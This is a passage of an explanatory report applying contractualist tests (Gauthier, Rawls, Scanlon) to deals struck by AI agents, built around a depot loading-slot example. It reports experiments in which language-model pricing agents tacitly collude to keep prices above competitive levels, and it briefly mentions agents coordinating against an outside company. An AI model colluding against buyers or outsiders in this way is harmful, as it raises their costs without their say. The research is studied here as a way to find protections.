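# Contractualist tests for agreements among AI agents: mutual advantage, the veil of ignorance and reasonable rejection

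## Three kinds of contract test and what they judge

A contract test judges an agreement, rule or institution by whether the people who live with it have reason to accept it. These tests come from social contract theory, a family of views in moral and political philosophy on which the agreement of everyone subject to an arrangement shows that it is just, legitimate or binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* (1996, revised 2017) traces the idea back at least to Epicurus. Thomas Hobbes gave it its modern form, Locke, Rousseau and Kant reworked it, and John Rawls revived it in the second half of the twentieth century after long neglect.

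Philosophers developed these tests for states and for morality in general, but they now also apply to the smaller and much more frequent agreements that AI agents make. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents running on the company's model Claude bargained over employees' belongings for one week in December 2025 and closed 186 deals. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025) expect a whole economic layer in which agents transact at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that Anthropic, before sending its own agents into everyday bargaining, is asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side. That question is about what a negotiator owes the other party, and the value of the deals can't answer it.

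In this report, an agreement is any deal, rule or division of resources that two or more AI agents settle on, whether or not they state it. The agents that make it are its parties. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and an outsider is anyone the agreement affects who had no part in making it.

### A deal that is efficient and looks wrong

Three delivery agents, A, B and C, share a depot with too few loading slots at peak hours. Each acts for a different client, and they must agree on who loads when. If they don't agree, each client gets 10 a week from whatever slots it can grab. This outcome is called the no-agreement point. The agents can choose among three ways to divide the slots.

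| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Option 1 | 90 | 40 | 12 | 142 |
| Option 2 | 50 | 45 | 30 | 125 |
| Option 3 | 36 | 36 | 34 | 106 |

The payoffs are the weekly value to each client, in units that allow comparison between clients. (That is a large assumption. Adding the payoffs up depends on it, whereas a good deal of bargaining theory can do without it.)

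Suppose the agents settle on Option 1. It does well on both standard measures, Pareto efficiency and total welfare. An option is Pareto efficient when no available alternative makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. Moving from Option 1 to Option 2 would lower A's payoff by 40, and moving to Option 3 would lower A's by 54 and B's by 4. Total welfare is the sum of everyone's payoffs, which utilitarians want to maximize, and Option 1 has the largest sum in the table, 142. Every client also ends up above 10. But C's client gets only 2 of the 112 units that cooperation adds to what the three would have had without a deal, although the deal needs C's acceptance as much as A's.

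Pareto efficiency doesn't help here, because Options 2 and 3 are also Pareto efficient. Moving from Option 2 to Option 1 makes B and C worse off, and moving from Option 2 to Option 3 makes A and B worse off. Any move away from Option 3 makes C worse off. Only the no-agreement row is inefficient. Even an option that gave A 200 and the others nothing would be Pareto efficient, since every alternative would give A less.

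Whether an option is Pareto efficient also depends on which other options are on the list. If the clients could pay one another, A's client could take Option 1 and pay 5 to B's client and 18 to C's, leaving them with 67, 45 and 30. Option 2 would then no longer be Pareto efficient, because A's client would do better than under Option 2 and nobody would do worse. The table does not include such payments so far. Later steps add a fourth option and D, an outsider whom the slots affect.

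Efficiency and total welfare are facts about payoffs, whereas the legitimacy of an agreement depends on whether each person who has to live with it has adequate grounds to accept it. Darwall draws this distinction in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, a review of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's essays. Welfare still matters on Scanlon's view, but because it gives individuals grounds for accepting or rejecting principles, and the value of the outcome is not the basic issue. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes a related objection to AI systems that maximise the satisfaction of preferences, since maximising takes no account of who gets what. He adds that people's active endorsement, through a vote for instance, can make principles binding in a way that a sound justification alone does not.

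Two agreements can even have identical payoffs and differ in legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry compares a principle that assigns burdens by race with one that assigns the same burdens at random. A person who loses out under the racial principle can object to being singled out by race, but not to the size of the burden, since somebody bears the same burden under the random principle. If the depot agents gave C's client the worst slots because of its owner's race, the table would not change.

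### Hobbes and Gauthier, Rawls, Scanlon

Hobbes supposed that people care mainly about themselves and are exposed to harm from one another, so each would do better under common rules. David Gauthier, the most influential modern philosopher in this line, set out in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) to show that rational self-interest gives people reason to be moral. Much of his problem was to explain why the parties would keep a deal once they had made it. Cooperation is often a prisoner's dilemma, in which whoever cheats while the others keep their word does best. Everyone can see this, so everyone cheats and ends up worse off than if they had all kept their word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* entry, Gauthier's answer is that people who dispose themselves to act morally towards others with the same disposition can win one another's trust and so cooperate.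 He also proposed choosing among possible deals by measuring relative concession, the share of its largest possible gain that a party gives up. Following Gauthier, the mutual-advantage test asks whether each party, out of self-interest, would make the deal and keep it.

Rawls distrusted bargaining as a source of fairness because a bargain rewards people for what they can threaten, a result he described as "to each according to his threat advantage". In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he imagined people choosing principles for their society from an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides their talents, their convictions and their place in that society. They still choose out of self-interest, but because they could turn out to be anyone, they have to consider everyone's interests. An agreement passes the veil test if someone who did not know which position they would occupy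 would choose it. Rawls thought such a chooser would be cautious, and people who run the test often turn that caution into maximin, the rule that picks the option whose worst-off person does best. Rawls designed the device for the general framework of a liberal society, which is far from a depot timetable. Gabriel has brought it somewhat closer by asking what principles people would choose to regulate AI if they knew neither who they were nor what they believed.

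Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) does not use the veil. People know their own circumstances, and they take account of others because they want to be able to justify themselves to them. An act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject when everyone is informed, free from pressure and looking for terms that all can agree on. A deal therefore fails the rejection test if, for every principle that permits it, someone could reasonably reject that principle. Applying the test means comparing individuals' complaints one against another, without adding them up.

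Philosophers usually class Gauthier as a contractarian and Rawls and Scanlon as contractualists. Contractarianism is the Hobbesian view, in which self-interested bargainers accept moral rules because they benefit from them. Contractualism starts from people of equal standing who owe one another justification. Rawls counts as a contractualist even though the choosers behind his veil are as self-interested as Gauthier's bargainers, because the veil makes them equals by stopping any of them from using an advantage over the rest. The categories are imprecise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contemporary approaches warns, and views within a category often differ as much as views across the two.

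Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, draws the line more sharply. On his view, justification is "interactive", meaning that whether my reasons for rejecting a principle are sufficient depends on the reasons that people in other positions have for wanting it. He denies that justification is interactive for Gauthier, or for Gerald Gaus, a later philosopher who holds that a justifiable rule is one that every citizen has sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer to having no rule at all. On their views, other people's reasons count with me only if I happen to care about them or if their behaviour will affect me. Scanlon concludes that a single person who thinks the needy undeserving can block any duty to help them. Gaus sees this veto as the way to respect each person, but Scanlon asks whether it respects those whose need is dismissed.

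At the depot, the non-interactive question for A's client is whether it has reason to prefer some option to 10 a week. The interactive question is how its reasons for wanting 90 compare with the reasons C's client has for wanting more than 12. Someone who has to check thousands of deals would understandably prefer the non-interactive question, because it needs only each client's own payoffs and assumes very little about anybody's good will. Some contract theorists recommend planning for self-seeking people, even though most people are not like that, so that the rules still work when people lack virtue. Others reply that such rules will look silly and inefficient to people who can trust one another. An agent instructed to maximise its client's payoff probably fits the self-interested model better than any person does, though the clients may not fit it at all.

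The names are less reliable in writing about AI. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems approximate the agreements that rational parties would reach, and call the proposal contractualist. In their contract, self-interested agents freely agree because each expects to do better than with its best outside option. That is much closer to Gauthier than to Scanlon, and a footnote in the paper lists reasonable rejection as an alternative aim. So someone who receives the verdict of a "contractualist" check should find out whether it measured each party's gain over the no-agreement point or compared one person's reasons with another's.

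The tests also judge different things. The mutual-advantage test can judge a single deal among particular parties. Rawls's choosers pick general principles, and Scanlon asks about principles that permit an act, so both of their tests have to treat a division of slots as an instance of some rule. "Whoever bargains best gets the morning slots" and "the client with the most parcels gets the morning slots" might both permit Option 1, and C's client could object strongly to one rule and weakly to the other.

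### Actual and hypothetical agreement

Rawls's contract is hypothetical, and Ronald Dworkin argued in *The Original Position* (1973) that it cannot bind anyone, because a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". He imagines two people who find, in the middle of a poker hand, that the deck is one card short. The player who is about to win refuses to throw the hand in, and the other can point out that he would have agreed to do so if anyone had raised the possibility before play began. Dworkin grants that this may be true but holds that it adds nothing, because the reason to throw the hand in is that doing so is fair and sensible, and the imagined agreement only draws attention to that. An imagined agreement does not always show what is fair. A man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned its worth, does not have to sell it at that price on Wednesday.

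Many contract theorists now accept most of this and give the agreement a more modest role, as a test that brings out what reasons people have. We describe some choosers and their situation and work out which rule they would pick. The result matters to real people to the extent that they share the choosers' reasons, or could share them. Rawls's answer was that we accept the conditions he wrote into the original position, or could come to accept them on reflection. Scanlon goes further and regrets having called his theory "contractualism", because the name suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement, when in his view it rests on the reasons individuals have to accept or reject principles. On any of these readings, how much it matters that the choosers would have agreed depends on how they are described.

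An actual agreement is different. Dworkin says that signing a contract is a strong reason why it is fair to hold someone to it, even if they miscalculated their own interest. C's client would have weaker grounds to protest if it had agreed to 12 itself than if somebody merely argued that it would have agreed.

But its agent accepted the offer on its behalf. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models buying and selling agents as constrained delegates, which act under limits set by their principals, such as a spending cap or a minimum estimated surplus. Suppose C's client had told its agent to take anything above 10, and the agent accepts 12. The acceptance shows only that the offer was above the client's limit. An agent's refusal can be equally uninformative. In Xie's model, the two sides may estimate a good's worth differently, and when each applies the same rule of equal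 surplus to its own estimate, they can fail to trade. Proof that an agent carried out its mandate correctly also does not show that its estimate was right.

Acceptance also depends on the alternative. In one bargaining game, two players each write down a claim on a pot of money, and both get nothing if the claims together exceed it. If the pot is 100, a player who expects the other to claim 99 does best to claim 1. The resulting deal is Pareto efficient and both players chose it, but the player who gets 1 chose it mostly because of what they expected the other to claim. Contract theories normally rule out force and fraud in making the agreement, and Levine and colleagues also rule out manipulation. The hard cases are similar ones, in which a party agrees to bad terms because the alternative is extreme poverty.

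Another question is when a client's choice of mandate amounts to consent. In *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon (2025) separates the moral question of which facts about a person count as giving consent, or as taking on an obligation, from the question of when blame is appropriate. For a delegated deal, the relevant facts would include what the client knew when it set the limits and whether it had any real chance to set them differently. Few clients will review each deal afterwards if agents transact at the speeds Tomašev and colleagues describe.

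Consent also binds only those who gave it. David Hume made this point against theories that based a government's authority on a historical contract, since our ancestors' consent does not bind us. D, at the depot, has no agent in the negotiation, so nothing that A, B and C accept can count as acceptance by D.

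## Deciding who may object

D never accepted the deal at the depot, but people can have a complaint about a deal they had no say in. So anyone who runs a contract test has to decide whose complaints to hear before weighing them, and this choice can determine the result. If only the clients of A, B and C may object, a timetable that leaves all three better off will look hard to fault, even if it ruins a neighbour.

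### The people behind the agents

Each agent at the depot is a delegate, so its client is the natural person to object. Agent C does not earn the 12 a week, and it loses nothing if the deal falls through. If C's client has a complaint, C can at most state it on the client's behalf.

American law has a similar rule about whom an agent's contract binds. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms. According to the official comment, the intention a contract requires comes from how people program and use the machine. Hoffman, in *Agentic...Zombies?*, calls this an attribution rule, meaning that the law treats the agent's acts as the deployer's.

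Hoffman is replying there to James Toomey, a fellow contracts scholar, who thinks this attribution is a fiction that still needs a justification. Toomey imagines one language model offering 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepting. Under a strict "objective" theory of contract, in which only the parties' outward statements count, this is a binding deal. Toomey finds that absurd. The usual reasons for enforcing contracts, such as autonomy and reliance, all refer to the mental states of persons. And on one view of language, a model's output means nothing, because no speaker is trying to communicate anything.

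Hoffman is mostly persuaded about two models that trade messages with nobody's interests at stake, but not about agents that people deploy. A supplier who shipped the widgets relied on the agent's acceptance, and if "my agent did it" were a good defence, companies would deploy agents more aggressively and disclaim more of what the agents do. Air Canada tried a similar defence when its customer-service chatbot promised a refund that the airline's published policy did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline liable.

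Attribution determines whom a contract binds, and anyone it binds surely has standing to object. Attribution does not show how good the objection is. Hoffman describes a company that gives a procurement agent broad authority. Over one weekend the agent completes 12,000 transactions, and because of a configuration error it accepts a clause that makes the company indemnify its suppliers. On Monday the company takes the goods and pays the invoices, and by accepting the benefit it may have ratified terms that nobody there has read.

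Scanlon's account of responsibility helps with a case like this, because he thinks the opportunity to choose can matter even when a person makes no conscious choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of someone who knows the deadline for collecting theatre tickets, forgets, and is responsible for missing the play. A company that could easily have capped its agent's authority is in much the same position. A small client whose agent came with fixed settings had no such opportunity, so its complaint about the same clause would be stronger.

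The principal is not always obvious. Hoffman lists the parties a single failed transaction can affect, including the buyer, the supplier, the procurement platform, the providers of the agent framework and of the model, the tool vendors and the payment processor. Most of them did not send the agent to bargain, and building the model does not make a company the agent's principal. But a platform that gives shoppers a free agent may also earn a commission on what the agent buys. In that case, the tester needs to know whose payoff the agent was raising before treating its acceptance as the shopper's.

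### What an AI would need to object for itself

All this assumes that the agents have no claims of their own. On Scanlon's account, we owe people justification because they can assess reasons and justifications. He also requires individuals to object on their own behalf, usually because a principle burdens them or fails to respect their standing. To object, an AI would therefore need both the ability to judge the reasons others give it and reasons of its own that the deal affects.

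Current language models can write out an assessment of reasons, but on Toomey's account the words "I object" from a model would not be an objection at all. That dispute is hard to settle, but it is easier to judge whether a delivery agent has grounds to object. Agent C would press for a bigger share just as hard if its instructions named a different client, which suggests that the interest it presses is not its own. A deal about the agent itself, such as two companies agreeing to modify or delete it, would be a better candidate for a complaint of its own, but only if what happened to the agent mattered to it.

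Being unable to speak need not exclude anyone. Scanlon suggests that we might justify principles to trustees who speak for animals, though he allows that our duties to animals may lie outside the part of morality his theory covers. Utilitarians object that trustees are unnecessary, since tormenting an animal is wrong simply because the animal suffers. Contractualists can reply that we cannot meaningfully justify ourselves to an animal, so wronging one differs from wronging a person.

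A trustee can speak for a party that cannot speak for itself, but only if that party has interests to represent. A trustee for a dog can point to its pain, but a trustee for agent C would have little to add to the client's instructions without evidence that things can go well or badly for C itself.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind say they think it is a mistake to look for the qualifying properties. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers on an entity, often to solve a practical problem. The community can confer only part of the bundle. It could make an AI liable to sanctions without giving it a vote, or let it make contracts without deciding whether it is conscious.

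Their examples are a ship and a river. A ship's legal status lets people make claims against it, and a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay a claim, because ships can do great harm while their owners are far away and hard to sue. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personhood in 2017, and the river's status instead gives people duties towards it. The law recognises the river as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have a duty of guardianship towards it, and contains no claim that the river is conscious.

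If we apply this view to Scanlon's test, the power to reject a principle becomes part of the bundle. An AI could reasonably reject a deal only once its community had given it that standing. Testers would then not have to decide whether the AI is conscious, a question they can't settle. This also fits the way communities extend standing gradually in practice. Leibo and colleagues say that to call an AI a person is to make an emphatic political claim about which obligations should take precedence, and a community can come to accept such a claim.

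A contract test is supposed to check a community's rules, and it can't do this if those rules decide who may object. For Scanlon, a person has standing whether or not anyone recognises it, so people whom a community ignores can object to being ignored. On the conferral view, they can't object until the community gives them standing. That may be tolerable for delivery software, but it is a serious defect when the view is applied to human beings like D.

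The conferral view is much stronger on who should answer for a deal. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harms someone, there may be no person to sue, so they suggest that a court could seize its operating funds, as it would seize a ship. If agent A had no owner, the 90 a week it wins under Option 1 would go to nobody, and it is hard to see whose complaint the contract tests could weigh against giving most of it to C's client. An agent can therefore be answerable for a deal without having any complaint about it. In what follows, the depot's agents have no payoffs of their own.

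### Buyers in a market of pricing agents

Most outsiders are ordinary people, so their status raises no such puzzle, but nobody bargains with them. The best evidence of what this can cost them comes from tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so in words. Economists measure it against two benchmarks. At the competitive price, also called the Nash price, no seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is what a single owner of all the firms would charge.

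Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents could not send messages, and neither was told that its competitor was a computer. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. One version of the instructions also warned against actions that undermine profitability, and another added that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. The researchers ran each version 21 times.

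Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions. The competitive price in this market is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. With the reminder about undercutting, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, and each firm earned 28.6 a round, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price and 33.8 at the monopoly price. With the warning about profitability, prices were higher and profits came close to the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues repeated the warning version in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. Buyers paid an average of 1.79 and each firm earned 27.2 a round, both about 22% above the competitive level. Judged only by the firms' payoffs, this arrangement is mutually advantageous.

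It is less clear whether this is an agreement. One reason to call it one is that Fish and colleagues found that the agents tended to answer price cuts with cuts and rises with rises, as sellers do when they hold a cartel together by threat. The researchers also reset the runs to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence from another run about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a substantially higher price than it had originally, which is good evidence that worries about price wars help to keep prices up.

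But high prices alone don't show how the agents sustain them. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) examined Q-learning agents, simpler programs that learn to price by trial and error, and found that retaliation was not what kept their prices high. So the depot's definition of an agreement, which includes tacit ones, should not cover every high price that agents reach. Buyers pay the same whether or not there is an agreement. Under Scanlon's test, their case can still turn on whether they could reasonably reject a principle that lets firms leave pricing to agents of this kind.

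Buyers' losses depend heavily on the model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the GPT-4 experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. With the warning about profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% of runs ended above the monopoly price. With the reminder about undercutting, the average price fell below the competitive level.

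A newer experiment, Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), has four firms run by small, cheap models from four providers, again without communication. Lee ran eleven mixes of models 20 times each for 200 rounds and measured profit on a scale from the competitive level (0%) to the monopoly level (100%). Markets of four Claude agents reached 79%, four Gemini agents 72%, and four DeepSeek agents 24%. With one agent from each provider, profit was close to the competitive level and buyers did nearly as well as under competition. Mixing models doesn't always protect buyers, though, since markets with two Gemini agents and two Claude agents reached 92%. Lee used a single prompt, and the ranking of the models will soon be out of date.

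The sellers' profits did not reliably indicate how much buyers lost. Four of the 20 Gemini markets got stuck at a price of 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, and each firm in them earned less than half its competitive profit. The agents described this in their notes as a stable, cooperative outcome. The GPT agents also drifted to high prices and earned less on average than they would have under competition, while their buyers did about as badly as under a cartel. A tester who looked only at the firms' payoffs there would conclude that the firms had failed to collude, and would miss the harm to buyers.

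Buyers may also find it hard to say whom to complain about. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini agents tended to pull prices up, but DeepSeek agents charged a few cents less and took more of the profit. Lee points out that a law aimed at the firm that raised the price would catch one that gained relatively little, while targeting the firm that profited most might catch one that never raised its price.

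Garra tested ways to make agents take account of buyers. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but did not remove the problem. Charging the agents for the damages a court might be expected to award brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a third seller that priced at random within the market pushed them lower still. Telling the agents about outsiders' interests therefore worked less well than changing what they stood to gain. Outsiders can suffer worse harms than high prices, as in July 2026, when several hundred OpenAI agents coordinated against an outside company.

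### Outsiders with nothing to offer

D runs a shop on the street beside the depot and has 20 a week when the agents make no deal. Options 1 and 3 don't affect the shop. Under Option 2, the vans queue across its entrance at its busiest hour, and D is left with 5.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Option 1 | 90 | 40 | 12 | 20 |
| Option 2 | 50 | 45 | 30 | 5 |
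| Option 3 | 36 | 36 | 34 | 20 |

Compared with no deal, Option 2 gives the clients of A, B and C 40, 35 and 20 more, while D loses 15. The three could pay D the whole 15 and still be 80 better off between them, but self-interest gives them no reason to, because they don't need D's cooperation. If only gains to the parties to the agreement matter under the mutual-advantage test, Option 2 passes despite D's loss.

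Critics of contractarianism have long argued that if morality rests on mutual benefit, we seem to owe nothing to anyone who can neither benefit nor harm us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of future generations, whose lives depend heavily on what we do but who can do nothing to us or for us. Gauthier himself accepted in *Morals by Agreement* that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality tied to mutual benefit.

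Contractarians can accept this and reply that the contract was never meant to be all of morality, and that sympathy or charity covers the rest. That isn't unreasonable, and Scanlon limits the scope of his own theory in a similar way. But Scanlon's limit leaves out animals and the natural environment, whereas this one can leave out the shopkeeper next door. Someone who relied on the mutual-advantage test alone would approve Option 2, and D would depend on charity.

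Another reply is that hardly anyone is powerless. Hobbes thought that even the weakest person could kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of others, so everyone has reason to seek peace with everyone else. D could complain to the council, sue, or park across the depot gate. This brings many outsiders into the bargain, but it protects them in proportion to the trouble they can cause, which is the feature of bargaining Rawls objected to. It also gives scattered buyers little protection if none of them knows that the prices are high.

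The parties to a bargain may also care about outsiders. Parents care about their children, who will care about theirs, so a bargain among the living might protect some later generations. If B's client is fond of the shop, B's instructions may rule out Option 2. But D's protection then depends on someone's fondness, which is what Scanlon objected to in Gauthier's view.

The reply that suits AI agents best is that they make deals repeatedly. A company whose agents make thousands of deals will be an outsider to many thousands more, so a rule against pushing burdens onto outsiders could benefit every company that accepts it. C's client might be glad of such a rule when another depot's vans block its own door. This gives self-interested principals a reason to protect people like D. The reason is much weaker when the people needing protection are nearly always outsiders, such as shoppers with no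 agents of their own. Gauthier's proviso, which limits bettering oneself by making others worse off, may protect D more directly, depending on how one defines what each person has without a deal.

The difficulty hardly arises for Scanlon, because people can reject a principle without having anything to trade. Future people can have objections even though nobody can bargain with them. The tester can also consider outsiders' objections without finding every outsider, by describing the positions that a principle puts people in, such as "someone whose shop entrance the vans block", and asking what anyone in that position would have reason to say.

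The danger in letting outsiders object is that somebody may have grounds to object to almost anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who wants none of the benefits of air travel and lives under a flight path, where falling debris kills him. Even before the accident, air travel exposed him to risk and gave him nothing in return, so he seems able to reject any principle that allows it. The most promising answer is to judge a broader principle, one that leaves people free to pursue their own ways of life even when some of these put others at a small risk. Jeb benefits from that freedom, and a rule strict enough to ground the planes would restrict him too.

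The clients could give D the same answer, since its shop presumably depends on deliveries that other agents arrange. That answer would work quite well for an occasional delay at the door. It is much less convincing for Option 2, because D is certain to lose three-quarters of its weekly payoff, and the clients would still have Options 1 and 3 under a principle that let agents share out loading slots only where this did not block the neighbours' doors. The rejection test determines how D's complaint ranks beside those of A, B and C.

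## Fixing what each party has without a deal

C's client gains 2 a week under Option 1 because it would have had 10 without a deal. If it would have had 15, Option 1 would leave it 3 worse off and its agent ought to refuse. The verdict of any test that counts gains therefore depends on the no-agreement point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractarianism lists the starting situation and a description of the parties and their motives as the two basic elements of a social contract. Contract theorists disagree sharply about both.

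### A fourth option and a threat

Suppose the agents find a fourth option for dividing the slots, which gives A's client 120, B's client 15 and C's client 5, and leaves D with 20. Option 4 is Pareto efficient, because A's client does worse under every other option on the list. But C's client would lose 5 compared with no deal, so C refuses, and the deal can't go ahead without C's agreement.

Suppose A can book slots it doesn't need and leave them empty without hurting its own client, so that C's client gets only 2 in a week without a deal. If A refuses everything except Option 4, C's best choice is to accept it, which gives C's client 5, a gain of 3. B's client gains 5 and A's gains 110. Since everyone gains, the deal meets the bare requirement of mutual advantage.

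| C's client without a deal | Gain from Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 24 | −5 |
| 2 | 10 | 28 | 32 | 3 |

The threat makes every option look better for C's client, although no payoff under any option has changed. A's client could even cite the gain of 10 under Option 1 as evidence of its generosity. (Option 4 can also distort a comparison just by being on the list, with nobody threatening anyone.)

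If the threat works, A never has to carry it out. The record would show only that three agents accepted terms better than no deal and that no slots were left empty. C might doubt the threat if blocking the slots would cost A's client money. But the economist Thomas Schelling showed that committing in advance to an action that would leave one worse off can change what others do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) recounts. A client could make such a commitment by instructing its agent to block the slots whatever the cost.

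### Braithwaite's musicians

The no-agreement point can favour one side without anyone making a threat. *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (Braithwaite, 1955) asks how two neighbours who disturb each other should divide their evenings. Luke is a classical pianist and Matthew is a jazz trumpeter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their payoffs as follows, on scales from 0 for each man's worst evening to 1 for his best.

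| In an evening | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 1 | 2/9 |
| Only Matthew plays | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

Braithwaite assumed that without an agreement both men would play. That is Luke's worst outcome, but Matthew would rather both play than neither. Matthew therefore has less to lose if they fail to agree, so he can hold out for better terms. Braithwaite concluded that a fair division would give Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's.

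The terms would change if a landlord banned all playing until the two men agreed. Luke would then have 1/6 without a deal and Matthew would have 0, his worst outcome. The division with the largest Nash product (the two men's gains multiplied together) gives Matthew about 93% of the evenings when no deal means noise and about 69% when it means silence, even though the men's tastes are the same in both cases.

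Rawls replied in a footnote to his 1958 article *Justice as Fairness* by changing the instruments. Suppose Matthew plays the drums and doesn't care whether Luke is playing too, and Luke plays sonatas on the violin. Matthew can have his best outcome every evening without a deal, so he has nothing to gain from one. On Braithwaite's analysis, it is then fair for him to play as often as he likes. Rawls thought this was clearly wrong, and that a method that takes people's preferences and relative positions as given can't tell us what is fair. He did not object to game theory as mathematics, or as an account of how amoral egoists might behave. So even if a bargaining model correctly predicted which slots A, B and C would settle on, C's client could still have a good complaint about them.

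Matthew's advantage, though, comes from a difference in taste and not from anything he has done to Luke, whereas A creates its advantage on purpose by blocking slots. Some theorists would disregard only A's advantage, and others would disregard Matthew's as well.

### Rival starting points

Hobbes and the economist James Buchanan start from what happens if talks fail and each party does its worst. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), Buchanan considers what people could take and defend with no law at all, and treats their rights as the product of an agreement they make from that position. The argument for this starting point is that people won't keep an agreement if they could do better by force. At the depot, it puts C's client at 2 and makes Option 4 acceptable. But it doesn't specify what a party's worst is. A might block slots only when this helps its own client, or it might do so purely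 to hurt C's client, even at a loss, which could leave C's client with nothing.

The game theorist Ken Binmore takes the status quo as the starting point in *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994, 1998), because people who can't agree on a reform will carry on as before. The status quo is easier for a tester to establish than what anarchy would have been like, since last month's slots can be looked up. But it includes the effects of earlier force. If A started blocking slots a month before the talks, last month's records would put C's client at 2, and relying on such records would give every agent a reason to start blocking slots before talks begin.

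Gauthier starts from the position each party would hold if no one had bettered themselves by worsening another's situation. He calls the rule against such gains the proviso, and adapted it from John Locke, who thought people could take things out of common ownership if they left "enough, and as good" for others. *Right constraints* (Lehning, 1990) quotes the rule as one that "prohibits bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another". It makes an exception for people who would otherwise worsen their own situation. To judge whether A has worsened C's situation, we compare it with what C could have expected if A had been absent.

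The proviso leaves a lot of inequality in place. Failing to help someone doesn't count as worsening their situation, so A's client needn't lend C's client a van. People also bring their own abilities to the bargain, so those with more to offer start in a stronger position. Someone who worsens another's situation can put it right by making up the loss in full, and needn't pay what the other could have charged in a market.

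If A's vans never came to the depot, more slots would be free and C's client might get 18 a week instead of 10. On a literal reading of the proviso, then, A worsens C's situation just by loading there. The proviso's exception seems to cover loading, since A's client would lose out if its vans stayed away. It doesn't cover blocking, because A has no need to book slots it leaves empty. Under the proviso, C's client therefore has 10 slots a week without a deal, and Option 4 fails. The proviso gives Luke less protection, since Matthew plays for his own pleasure and would worsen his own situation by stopping.

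D's position is less certain. The three clients would all still gain under Options 1 and 3, so they can't claim they needed Option 2 and would seem to owe D full compensation. However, Gauthier requires only that people's starting positions include nothing they gained by taking advantage of others, and he narrows "others" to fellow co-operators. D isn't one in this deal, though its shop may be one in the wider market. A tester who counts only A, B and C as co-operators would leave D as exposed as before.

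Lehning objects that the rights in Gauthier's starting point don't come from an agreement, so an important rule is in force before the bargaining begins. Lehning would prefer to settle the starting point through an earlier contract. That would be more consistent, although the parties to the earlier contract would need a starting point too.

Rawls and Scanlon exclude power altogether. In the 1958 article, Rawls suggests that people who can't win special advantages for themselves would begin from equality and accept an inequality only if everyone benefited from it. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes a later passage in which Rawls extends his point about threats to cover political power, wealth and native endowments. Matravers contrasts this with Hobbes's tradition, which allows and even commends the carrying over of natural inequalities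 into just outcomes.

According to Lehning, Rawls also saw no sense in asking how much better off people are than they would have been outside society. That is convincing for a whole society, since nobody can say what a surgeon would have earned without one, but much weaker for a depot, where the vans arrive every week whether or not the agents agree. Even so, Rawls could accept that C's client would get 10 without a deal and deny that this affects what is fair.

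Scanlon treats having no deal as one more alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people object to a principle by comparing what it does to them with what the alternatives would do to them and to others. A's power to block slots gives nobody a reason to accept a principle that favours A. C's client can therefore complain of getting 5 under Option 4 when other options would have given it 12, 30 or 34, and the complaint is just as strong if A can cut the client to 2.

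### Masters and slaves

A self-interested party might ask why it should respect the proviso when it could gain by ignoring it. Gauthier answers in *Morals by Agreement* with a story about a society of masters and slaves. The masters live off the slaves' work but have to pay for the means of coercion, and the slaves suffer under it. Someone proposes a bargain in which the masters free the slaves, the slaves go on serving voluntarily, and both sides share the savings from ending coercion. Everyone gains compared with slavery. But once the masters have given up their power, the former slaves have no reason to go on serving them.

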